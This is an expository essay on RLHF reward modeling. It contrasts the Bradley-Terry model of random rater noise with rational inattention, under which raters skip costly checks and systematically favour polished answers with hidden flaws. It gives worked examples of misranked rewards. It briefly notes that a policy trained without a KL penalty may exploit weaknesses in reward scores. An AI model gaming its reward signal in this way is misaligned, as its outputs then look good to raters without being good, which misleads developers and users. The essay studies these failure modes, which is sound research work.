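# Inattentive raters and random rater noise: two models of human error in reward modeling

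## What does a standard reward model assume about the people who rate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Raters compare outputs in pairs. The developer uses these comparisons to build a reward model, which gives any output a single score, and then trains the original system to produce outputs that score well.

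Raters make mistakes because they misread an answer, get tired, or skip a claim that would take ten minutes to check. Anyone who fits a reward model has to assume something about where these mistakes occur. Developers usually assume that raters err at random, and less often the further apart two outputs are in quality. Most don't state this assumption, because it is built into the formula they use to fit reward models. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, offers a different account, in which people decide how much to find out by weighing better decisions against the time and effort of getting information. If raters behave this way, their mistakes should be concentrated where checking takes a lot of effort, however large the difference in quality.

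### From a comparison to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes three stages. First, the developer takes a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on demonstration answers written by people. Writing good answers is slow, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer, so in the second stage people only compare answers. In one pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater picked the second answer. We can't tell from this choice alone whether the rater knew who held the office or simply liked the longer and more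 careful reply.

Each comparison enters the training data as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people choose the preferred answer under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The developer usually builds the reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number. Training adjusts the model until it tends to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones.

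The third stage trains the policy, the AI model that will face users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm tries to maximize the average score minus a penalty, which is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the model from the first stage. Without the penalty, the policy may start producing answers that exploit weaknesses in the scores. In this basic form of the procedure, raters don't look at any answers during the third stage, so their mistakes can affect the policy only through the scores.

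*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the scheme to deep neural networks, using video games and simulated robots instead of text. The raters were contractors with a sentence or two of instructions. They compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the average comparison took them three to five seconds. There was probably little for a rater to overlook in such short clips. Developers now use much the same formula for answers that cite case law or contain two hundred lines of code, where a rater can overlook more.

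### The Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose that a rater examined everything relevant to two outputs, A and B, and judged them by the criterion that the developer intended. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the value that the rater would then assign the deliberative reward, R*. The reward gap Δ is the difference in deliberative reward between the two, R*(A) − R*(B). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference between their scores. If the scores are the deliberative rewards, the formula is

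P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. At a gap of 0 the rater flips a coin. A gap of 1 gives 73% correct choices, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%.

Nobody observes Δ directly, so the developer works backward from the choices by maximum likelihood, which means picking the scores that would have made the actual choices most probable. In symbols, the fit maximizes the sum, over all comparisons, of

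log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score from the reward model. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and no other data bear on the two, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), very nearly 1. Only differences matter. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so comparisons can show how much better one answer is than another and never how good either is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences, which is the ordinary statistical tool for predicting a yes or a no.

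Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the Bradley-Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on rating chess players in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that his interest came from taste tests, in which people judge better if they face only a few samples at a time. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks tea over coffee two times in three, adding juice may draw choices from both but must leave the ratio of tea to coffee unchanged. The probability of choosing an option is then its "worth" divided by the total worth of everything available. With two options, and worth written as e raised to the score, this is the Bradley-Terry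 formula.

Researchers who study how machines learn goals from human behavior call this model Boltzmann rationality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines a Boltzmann-rational person as one who picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which relates the probability of a state to its energy by the same exponential rule. For two outputs, the rule gives a choice probability of σ(βΔ), so β scales the reward gap Δ. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better output approaches 1. Most work on reward learning leaves β out because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing β, as a footnote in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022)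 explains. The two are equivalent, and leaving β out is harmless, as long as β is the same for every comparison.

Jeon and colleagues offer one derivation of the Boltzmann model of choice. They assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward. The distribution that fits this description while assuming the least else, the one with maximum entropy, is the Boltzmann distribution. Economists can also derive the formula from the assumption that attention takes effort, which gives β a quite different meaning.

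### What the formula implies about mistakes

The predicted error rate falls as the gap grows, from 27% at a gap of 1 to 5% at a gap of 3 and under 1% at a gap of 5. A rater should therefore almost never choose a terrible answer over an excellent one. Christiano and colleagues found this assumption too strong in 2017 and assumed instead that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error that does not vanish for extreme gaps. Half of all random answers are right, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%. But this minimum is the same for every pair, so the model predicts the same error rate for two equally large differences even if anyone can see one and the other takes an hour to find.

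The formula also sets one noise level for all comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the Bradley-Terry assumptions that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference in rewards, and that preferences are independent across pairs, with no effects of the individual annotator. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, complain that earlier papers on RLHF never spelled the assumptions out, and then state them. In their model, every answer has a true utility, and each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias added and picks whichever answer looks better. To yield the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the biases on the two answers must follow the same logistic distribution for every pair, independently each time.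 The spread of error must therefore be the same for a pair of one-line greetings as for a pair of ten-page proofs. In the notation of Boltzmann rationality, this amounts to a single β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat β as a fixed measure of how noisy human feedback is overall.

The third implication is that a near-even split among raters counts as evidence that two outputs are nearly equal in value. Solving the formula for the gap in value gives zero when raters split 50 to 50 and 0.2 when they split 55 to 45. Xing objects that raters can also split about evenly when the difference is large but difficult to detect. The Bradley-Terry fit returns a small gap in both cases.

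An even split can also hide disagreement between raters, as in an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose the roast from diet 1 in only one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. In the pooled data, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and Bradley's test shows no sign that the diets differ. His test for disagreement between the judges gives a value that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The judges had different tastes, and neither need have made a mistake. But anyone who saw only the pooled votes and trusted the formula would have concluded that the diets made no difference to either judge.

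### The case for the formula

The model has lasted for good reasons. It needs one number per item, and raters only choose which of two items they prefer, so they don't have to agree on what a seven out of ten means. It is also easy to fit. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that the log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so a procedure that keeps increasing it won't get stuck at a local maximum below the best fit. Once one score is fixed as a reference point, a unique best fit exists if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other. This guarantee is weaker for neural networks because the log-likelihood is generally not concave in the network's weights.

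*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. The classical version of that result is hard to apply to language models, because each answer typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of rival language models, which had gathered over 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 matches per model. A reward model has to learn from comparisons of similar answers instead. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network which scores answers from their numerical features can still approach the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with those features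 and the training comes close enough to the best fit.

A reward model can tolerate a lot of noise if it is the kind the model assumes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, 33.6% of which differed from what a noiseless rater would have given. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that more samples are needed before the noise averages out. Some departures from the assumed kind of noise are tolerable too. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a Boltzmann model with a learned β approximates many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. It also found that assuming too high a β, which means trusting people too much, is particularly damaging.

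After long experience with food and consumer tests, Bradley concluded that the model usually fits. When it didn't, he often found that one item had a characteristic the others lacked, and people may have based their choices on that characteristic when comparing that item with others. This failure is more troubling than a high error rate because the recovery theorems all assume that the data follow the model, and collecting more labels doesn't make that assumption true.

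### Random and systematic error

An error is random if, given the true quality of the outputs, it does not depend on any of their other properties. Errors under the Bradley-Terry model are random in this sense because their frequency depends only on the gap in quality between the two outputs. A systematic error recurs whenever an output has a certain property.

Two groups of raters might compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with every rater right 80% of the time. In the first group, each rater has an independent 20% chance of error on every pair, as Bradley-Terry raters would if every reward gap were about 1.4. In the second group, all the raters err on the same 20 pairs and no others. These might be the pairs in which the worse answer cites a study that does not exist.

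If the majority decides each pair, five raters from the first group get about 94 of the 100 pairs right on average, and 25 raters get practically all of them right. The second group's majority gets 80 right however many raters vote. The first group's votes on each pair settle near 80 to 20 for the better answer, so a reward model fitted to them scores that answer higher. On 20 of the 100 pairs, the second group votes unanimously for the answer with the invented study, so the model learns to prefer it, and more votes from the same people don't correct the error.

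Reidsma and Carletta warned computational linguists of a related danger in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). A learning system copes with unreliable labels if the disagreements among coders look like noise, but it learns patterned disagreements along with the real regularities. Agreement between raters, the usual check on label quality, does not help here. Two raters from the first group are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on another 4%, so they agree 68% of the time. Two raters from the second group agree on every pair, so a developer who chose raters by agreement would drop the first group and keep the second.

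## What does a rater do when checking takes effort?

A rater can check whether a cited study exists by searching for it, but the search takes a few minutes, most cited studies do exist, and the rater has more answers to compare. The theory of rational inattention treats whether to search and which answer to pick as parts of the same decision. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) traces the theory to the economist Christopher Sims, who wanted to explain why prices and spending react slowly to news that anyone could read. He started from the observation that people don't necessarily take in the information available to them. They choose how much of it to process, and which parts.

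Early work on rational inattention dealt mostly with choices on a continuous scale, such as what price to charge. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) solved the model for a choice among separate options, which is the kind a rater faces.

### The rater's problem

The rater starts with a prior belief about the reward gap, based on experience and on features they notice at a glance, such as length, layout or a confident tone. A rater might believe that nine in ten polished answers are better than the plainer ones they are compared with.

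Next, the rater decides what to find out. The theory allows any kind of check. The rater can look up one citation, skim both answers, run a few lines of code, or use a check that is right only some of the time. Matějka and McKay give the example of a traveler choosing between two buses of unknown speed. With the same effort, the traveler can learn exactly how fast one bus is or get a vaguer idea of both. After the check, the rater updates the prior by Bayes's rule and picks the answer with the higher expected value.

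A rater who has to pick one of two answers needs only two possible findings, one for each choice. Learning anything more takes effort and doesn't change the choice. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that in a choice between two options, even learning the size of the difference is a waste. If the developer asks only which answer is better, the rater has no reason to find out how much better it is.

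The theory measures effort with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to remove it. A coin toss takes one question, and eight equally likely possibilities take three. If one polished answer in ten has a flaw, finding the flawed ones takes about 0.47 questions per answer. The average can be below one because a single question can cover several answers ("Is there a flaw in any of these five?"). The information a check provides, called mutual information, is the entropy before the check minus the average entropy after it. The formulas use natural logarithms, so a yes-or-no question about a coin toss counts as 0.69 units and the uncertainty about the flaw as 0.33.

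The rater then chooses the strategy that maximizes

expected payoff − λ × mutual information,

where λ, the information cost, is the amount of payoff that the rater gives up for one unit of information. The payoff here is the deliberative reward of the chosen answer, so the rater wants what the developer wants. Xing makes the same assumption. Any mistakes in this model come from the effort of checking, since the rater has no wish to mislead and no odd tastes.

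### From effort to choice probabilities

For two answers, A and B, the solution takes only a few lines. Let q be how often the rater picks A across all pairs that look like this one at first sight, and let p be how often the rater picks A in those pairs where the reward gap is Δ. The mutual information between the gap and the choice is the average, over all these pairs, of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

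This is zero if p equals q whatever the gap, as it does for a rater who ignores the gap altogether. Now suppose that the rater becomes slightly more likely to pick A when the gap is Δ. The expected payoff rises by Δ per unit of probability. The cost rises by λ times the distance between the log odds of p and the log odds of q. (Changing p also moves q a little, but the effects of that on the total cancel.) At the best strategy the gain equals the cost, which gives

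log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + Δ/λ.

The second term on the right is the reward gap multiplied by 1/λ, so the attention multiplier β is 1/λ. The first term is the default, η, which doesn't depend on the actual gap and raises the chance of picking A even when A is worse. Matějka and McKay prove the result for any number of options. The probability of picking an option is proportional to its average probability of being picked, before any checking, times e^(payoff/λ). They call this extension of the standard logit formula a generalized logit model.

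The model also determines the default, q, which must equal the average of p over all the gaps that the rater thinks possible. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, writes q equivalently as the number between 0 and 1 that maximizes the average of log(1 − q + q·e^(Δ/λ)). Nobody supposes that raters do this calculation. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the theory as an "as-if model" that fits best when people make the same kind of decision many times and can learn which checks are worth making. Their example is a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day and knows where to look. A rater with several hundred comparisons to make is in much the same position.

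The formula uses payoffs only after dividing them by λ, the information cost, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ. The rater checks more when more is at stake. A contractor who earns the same fee for a careless choice as for a careful one, and cares only half as much about getting it right, behaves like a rater whose λ is twice as high. At λ = 0 the rater always picks the better answer. As λ grows, the choice depends less on the actual answers and more on the prior.

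### When the result is the Boltzmann formula

If nothing distinguishes the two answers before the rater starts to read, then q is one half, the default is zero, and the probability of picking A becomes σ(Δ/λ). This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, or the Bradley-Terry formula if λ = 1. Matějka and McKay's proof requires that the prior stay the same when the two options are swapped. Nothing else about the prior affects the formula. A rater who expects tiny gaps follows the same curve as one who expects enormous gaps, because each adjusts their checking to the gaps they expect.

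The same rater can therefore be both inattentive and Boltzmann-rational. Matějka and McKay note that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise in people's judgments should follow the one distribution that yields the logit formula. The effort of paying attention provides a reason for the formula. It also changes the meaning of β, which now depends on how hard the answers are to check and how much the rater cares, rather than only on how erratic the rater is, as in the Boltzmann model.

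A single β for the whole dataset then also requires λ to be the same for every comparison. Suppose two pairs have the same gap of 2, and the answers in each look alike at first sight. If λ is 0.5 for the first pair and 4 for the second, the rater errs 2% of the time on the first and 38% of the time on the second. The rater can even make more mistakes on the pair with the larger gap, which the Boltzmann formula with one β rules out. For example, a gap of 3 at λ = 6 produces an error rate of 38%, while a gap of 0.5 at λ = 0.25 produces one of 12%.

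Wang estimates how much λ varies in a related setting, workers' decisions about whether to take short paid tasks on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The estimated cost of information is close to zero when a posting describes both what the worker must do and how much work there is, and higher when it doesn't. At the estimated costs, the average probability of taking a job is 2.6%. In the fitted model, it rises to 8.9% if those costs are halved and to 12.9% if information is free. The elasticity of job-taking with respect to the posted wage is 0.29 at the estimated costs and 0.04 with free information. Workers can see the wage without effort, so they rely on it more when the rest of the job is hard to learn about. These estimates assume that workers are rationally inattentive, so they can't test that theory, but they suggest that the wording of a task can change λ a great deal.

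The other requirement, that the answers look alike beforehand, fails whenever one answer makes a better first impression.

### A polished answer with a hidden flaw

Suppose a rater is comparing a polished answer with a plain one. In 90% of such pairs, the polished answer is better by 1. In the other 10%, it has a hidden flaw, such as an invented study, and is worse by 2. The rater knows these figures but can't tell which kind of pair this is without checking.

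At λ = 1, the solution is q = 0.983, so the rater picks the polished answer in about 98% of all pairs. The default is log(0.983/0.017), or about 4.0. When the polished answer has the flaw, the reward gap lowers the log odds of picking it by 2, to about 2.0, so the rater still picks it 88% of the time. A Boltzmann rater with β = 1 has no default and picks it σ(−2) = 12% of the time. The table shows how often each rater picks the polished answer at three information costs, with β set to 1/λ for the Boltzmann rater.

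| Information cost λ | Inattentive rater, answer sound | Inattentive rater, answer flawed | Boltzmann rater, answer sound | Boltzmann rater, answer flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 14% | 88% | 2% |
| 1 | 99% | 88% | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 27% |

The inattentive rater is very sensitive to how much effort checking takes. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 raises the share of missed flaws from 14% to 88%, and by λ = 2 the rater has stopped checking and always picks the polished answer. The Boltzmann rater gets worse gradually.

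At λ = 1, the inattentive rater makes fewer mistakes than the Boltzmann rater, choosing wrongly in 9% of all pairs instead of 25%. The Boltzmann rater makes most of its mistakes by rejecting polished answers that have nothing wrong with them. It would raise its average payoff from 0.63 to 0.70 by always picking the polished answer without reading anything. About 94% of the inattentive rater's mistakes favor a flawed answer, compared with 5% of the Boltzmann rater's.

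At λ = 1, the rater checks only a little. Settling the question completely would raise the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.90 but take 0.33 in effort, so it isn't worthwhile. The best strategy is a light check that takes 0.0167 in effort and raises the average payoff by 0.0173. In 98% of pairs, this check lowers the rater's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to 9%, and the rater picks the polished answer. In the remaining 2%, it raises the estimate to 67%, and the rater picks the plain answer. If a flawed answer contains a single false claim, looking up one claim in nine would catch about as many flaws.

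### When the rater never checks

A rater who never checks picks the polished answer every time, so q equals 1. This is the best strategy if a small step down from q = 1 would not improve matters, which in this example means

0.9·e^(−1/λ) + 0.1·e^(2/λ) ≤ 1.

Each term is e raised to the plain answer's advantage (−1 or 2) divided by λ, weighted by how often the case occurs. The sum is 1.07 at λ = 1, where the rater checks, and 0.82 at λ = 2, where the rater doesn't. The rater stops checking when λ reaches about 1.07, so the rater who misses 88% of flaws at λ = 1 is already close to not checking at all. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) gives general necessary and sufficient conditions for which options a rationally inattentive person will consider at all.

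Under this condition, the rater would start checking again if the flaw were serious enough or common enough. Seriousness has a large effect because the loss is in an exponent. At λ = 2, the rater would start to check if the flaw made the polished answer worse by a little more than 3, instead of 2. At λ = 1, the rater checks only if more than 9% of polished answers have the flaw. The rater misses 88% of the flaws when 10% of polished answers have one, but would miss only 36% if 20% did. If only 5% did, the rater could reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort, and would miss every flaw.

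Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same pattern in hiring. An employer must accept or reject an applicant who is worth half a unit more or less than the alternative, and the employer's prior expectation may already reflect the applicant's gender or race. If the expectation for a group is 0.2 above the value of rejecting, the effort of paying attention adds a bias of about 0.1 in the group's favor. At 0.35 the added bias is about 0.5, which is larger than the difference in expectations that caused it. Beyond about 0.4 the employer accepts everyone in the group without checking, and if the expectation is equally far below the value of rejecting, the employer rejects everyone without checking. A response's polish can work like group membership for a rater, because it is visible at once, correlates with quality on average, and determines whether the rater checks any further.

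### Right on average and wrong about the flaw

At λ = 2, the rater always picks the polished answer and is therefore wrong in every pair where that answer has the flaw. The rater correctly believes that 10% of polished answers have the flaw, and correctly expects an average payoff of 0.7 from picking them. When checking takes this much effort, no other strategy would do better.

Both statements are true because they average over different sets of pairs. The prior is correct across all the pairs that look alike at first sight, and the errors cancel out only across that whole set. They don't cancel within the 10% of pairs that contain the flaw, because the rater treats those pairs exactly like the other 90%. The error is therefore systematic, and the size of the gap doesn't explain it. If the polished answer were worse by the same 2 because it was obviously in the wrong language, the rater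 would notice without effort and reject it.

Adding votes from raters who have the same experience and find checking equally effortful makes the majority slightly more likely to pick the flawed answer. At λ = 1, the majority of five such raters would pick it about 99% of the time, even if they checked independently, compared with about 1% under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

All of this assumes a correct prior. Maćkowiak and colleagues stress that the theory doesn't need one, and that a wrong prior can do more damage here than in models where people get information without effort, because it also misdirects the checking. Suppose the flaw rate rises from 10% to 30% and the rater at λ = 1 doesn't notice. The rater keeps to the old strategy and still misses 88% of the flaws, while a rater who knew the new rate would miss 19%. The first rater is also no longer right on average, and the average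 payoff from these choices drops from 0.72 to 0.16.

### How much depends on measuring effort by entropy

Matějka and McKay say that their results "depend crucially on the cost function", by which they mean the use of entropy. They defend it on the grounds that entropy is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions when someone is free to choose the questions. The total cost need not be proportional to entropy. If each extra unit of information costs more than the last, the formula for choice probabilities still holds, with λ replaced by the cost of the last unit. If the rater instead has a fixed amount of attention, the formula also holds, but higher stakes no longer lead to more checking.

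Entropy is a poor measure of effort when people have to judge by eye. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the example of judging how many balls are on a screen. If there are only two possible numbers, entropy gives the same effort for telling 49 from 51 as for telling 10 from 90, but in experiments people find the first pair much harder to tell apart. A rater comparing two nearly identical paragraphs may have the same difficulty. Entropy seems more suitable when the rater can go straight to the relevant fact, such as by searching for a citation.

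Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, replace entropy with a broad family of cost functions called generalized entropies. The choice still depends on each option's payoff plus a shift determined by how often the person picks each option on average, so something like the default remains, but the curve need not be logistic. They prove that for every model in which people choose by value plus random noise, whatever the noise distribution, some cost function in the family makes a rationally inattentive person choose with the same probabilities. The reverse also holds, if options the person never picks count as having a value of minus infinity. A curve based on the normal distribution is therefore as compatible with attention that takes effort as the logistic one.

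The larger family can also describe checks that tell the rater about several options at once. Fosgerau and colleagues mention a shopper who looks at one vegetable and learns something about the freshness of the others. Similarly, a rater who checks a study cited in one answer would learn something about another answer that cites it. Fosgerau and colleagues compare ordinary entropy with a version that allows shared information, using five options split into a group of three and a pair. Options share information only within their own group. The person finds the best option 28% of the time with ordinary entropy and 35% with shared information. In the second case, the person also picks each option in the group of three more often than each option in the pair (22% against 17%), although all five are equally good on average.

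This equivalence holds for a given set of options and a given prior. It can fail when the set changes, because the person may then check different things. In an example from Matějka and McKay, someone chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one worth either 0 or 1, and is confident enough that the risky one is worth 0 to take the safe one without checking. Then a third option is added, which brings a large gain if the risky option is worth 0 and a large loss if it is worth 1. The person now has a reason to check, and sometimes learns that the risky option is the best of the three. Adding the third option therefore makes the risky one more likely to be chosen, which can't happen if people choose by value plus random noise. Similarly, a rater comparing three answers might catch a flaw that the same rater would miss when comparing two.

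The case of the rater who never checks does not seem to depend on entropy-based costs. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) uses another family of costs for a choice between two options, and finds that a strong enough prior still leads people to pick the same option every time. The prior needn't be as strong when attention takes more effort. An all-or-nothing check leads to a similar result in the polished-answer example. If the only way to find the flaw is to run the whole program, and running it always reveals the flaw, checking raises the rater's average payoff from 0.7 to 0.9. A rater for whom the effort outweighs that gain of 0.2 will skip the check and pick the polished answer every time.

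## What does a standard reward model learn from inattentive raters?

A rationally inattentive rater's default and information cost can both change from one comparison to the next, and a standard reward model makes no allowance for this. Xing works out what such a model learns, starting from the formula

log odds of preferring A to B = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward gap, β is the attention multiplier and η is the default. Xing calls this the attention-scaled channel. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which η is 0 and β is 1 for every pair.

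### How the channel relates to rational inattention

The channel looks just like the formula that Matějka and McKay derived, but Xing says that rational inattention motivates the channel and does not imply it. The derived formula gives the rater's choice for one set of facts, such as a polished answer that contains a flaw. The average choice across sound and flawed answers need not follow the formula. The formula also fails for a rater who already knows the gap, because that rater picks the better answer every time. It fails for a rater who never checks, too, because that rater always chooses the same answer and the log odds are infinite.

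Xing identifies one case in which the channel holds exactly, when the facts about the two answers are fixed, the rater doesn't know them beforehand, and the rater's best strategy leaves some chance of choosing either answer. The formula then gives the probability of each choice under the actual facts. The earlier polished-answer example meets these conditions at λ = 1, but not at λ = 2, where the rater never checks.

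In this exact case, the default follows from the rater's prior and the information cost. Elsewhere Xing lets η take any value, so it can also represent the effects of order, format or eye-catching features, and lets β be any nonnegative number. A low β may then reflect a lack of skill or a lack of effort. With β and η this free, the channel alone no longer predicts which comparisons will get little attention. Xing's theorems describe what a reward model learns if β and η vary in a given way, but not how they vary among real raters.

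### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" if the two answers have nearly the same value, and "hard because hidden" if one is much better in a way that raters seldom notice. Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.2 and raters give it full attention (β = 1). Another pair has a gap of 4 but β is only 0.05, perhaps because the worse answer is fluent and subtly misleading. The log odds of choosing the better answer are 0.2 for both pairs, so raters choose it 55% of the time and a standard Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.2 for each.

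Ten thousand votes on each pair would put the estimate within about 0.04 of 0.2. But the estimate measures βΔ, which equals the reward gap only in the close pair. Someone who follows a randomly chosen rater also loses far more reward in the hidden pair, 1.8 on average compared with 0.09 in the close pair.

A default can also produce an even split. If β = 1 and raters give an answer a default of 2, but it is worse than the alternative by 2, the two terms cancel and the vote is 50 to 50.

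### When one score per answer is enough

Suppose that many raters compare a fixed set of answers to one prompt, so that we know the log odds for each pair. Differences in score always add up to zero around a loop of answers, but these log odds may not. For example, if A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 2 more than C, then A must score 3 more than C, so the differences from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

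Xing proves that a single score per answer can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every such cycle. In that case, one answer can be given a score of zero, and the score of each other answer is the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons connecting it to that answer. All chains give the same result because every cycle sums to zero.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, state the same condition and give an example that violates it. Raters prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. Each preference has log odds of log 2, or 0.69, so the sum around the cycle is 2.08. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the responses equal scores and predicts an even split for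 every pair. In their theory, such cycles come from pooling raters with different tastes, so a nonzero sum doesn't prove that anyone was inattentive.

Inattention does not always create cycles. If there are no defaults and β is the same for every pair, the fitted scores equal βR*, so the ranking is right and only the scale is wrong. Raters who attend half as closely to everything halve every score, and a developer could compensate by halving the constant on the Kullback-Leibler penalty when training the policy.

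*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) supports this with a more general theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what a person does instead of from comparisons. It shows that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still ranks all policies correctly if it has the wrong β, and that no other error in the rater model is harmless in this sense. The theorem covers a single wrong β across all situations, but not a β that varies between situations, as it would if information costs were uneven.

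### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Xing's main example has three answers with deliberative rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. There are no defaults, and only attention varies. B and C might be two versions of the same program, one missing a line, so raters quickly see the difference. A might solve the problem differently, which makes it hard to compare with either. The table shows the log odds Xing assumes, where ε is a small positive number, and the log odds the Bradley-Terry fit implies if all three pairs are equally common.

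| Pair | Reward gap | Attention β | Actual log odds | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

Most raters choose the better answer in every pair, but the log odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε rather than zero, so no scores can reproduce them. The developer can still fit scores by maximum likelihood, and the solution is unique. Xing proves that, when the log odds are small, this solution is approximately a weighted projection. The projection gives the scores whose differences are closest to the actual log odds by least squares, with each pair weighted by its share of the sample. The approximation has an error of order ε³ and works because the logistic function is almost a straight line near 50%.

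With equal weights, the least-squares condition says that each answer's fitted log odds against the other two must add up to the same total as its actual log odds. Set the score of C to 0 and write x and y for the scores of A and B. Then

(x − y) + x = ε + ε

(y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε.

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best answer and won both of its comparisons.

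B comes first because it beats C by so much. At ε = 0.4, raters prefer A to B and A to C by about 60 to 40, and B to C by about 88 to 12. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 120 votes, B wins 128 and C wins 52. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier result that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their Borda count, which here is the number of votes won. The small-ε formula is approximate at ε = 0.4, but Xing confirms that the exact fit also puts B first. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

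The reversal depends on preferences being weak. If all three log odds grow in the same proportion, A ranks first again once raters prefer it to B more than about 65% of the time. By then B already wins nearly all its comparisons with C, so stronger preferences can add few more wins.

The learned ranking also depends on which pairs the developer sampled. To make the cycle sum to zero, the fit must remove a total of 5ε from its three steps, and it removes more from pairs with fewer comparisons. With equal numbers it removes 5ε/3 from each, which turns A's lead of ε over B into a deficit of 2ε/3. If comparisons of A with B make up 80% of the sample and the other two pairs share the rest equally, A leads B by about 0.7ε. A comes first whenever comparisons of A with B make up more than half of such a sample, even though the raters behave identically in every case. If the Bradley-Terry model were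 correct, the estimates would converge to the same values regardless of this choice of pairs, which would affect only the speed of convergence.

Fitting a single score to each item discards any part of the preferences that such scores can't reproduce. This part, the cyclic energy, makes up 31% of the total in the three-answer example, measured by squared log odds. Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't recover it.

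The example also shows a difference between comparisons and demonstrations. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality can recover the best policies from a demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. In a given situation, a demonstrator chooses among all the actions at once, so each action has one probability, and some set of scores always fits those probabilities. A rater who sees two answers at a time can favor B over C far more strongly than the other choices would suggest, which is why A comes second even though it wins every comparison it is in.

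In Xing's theorems, each answer has its own freely adjustable score. A neural reward model instead computes scores from features of the answers, and may not be able to tell some answers apart. In Dong and colleagues' three-response cycle, a model that uses only one of two features must give the first and third responses the same score, so it predicts an even split where raters prefer the third by two to one. A model that uses both features can tell all three responses apart, but it can't fit the cycle.

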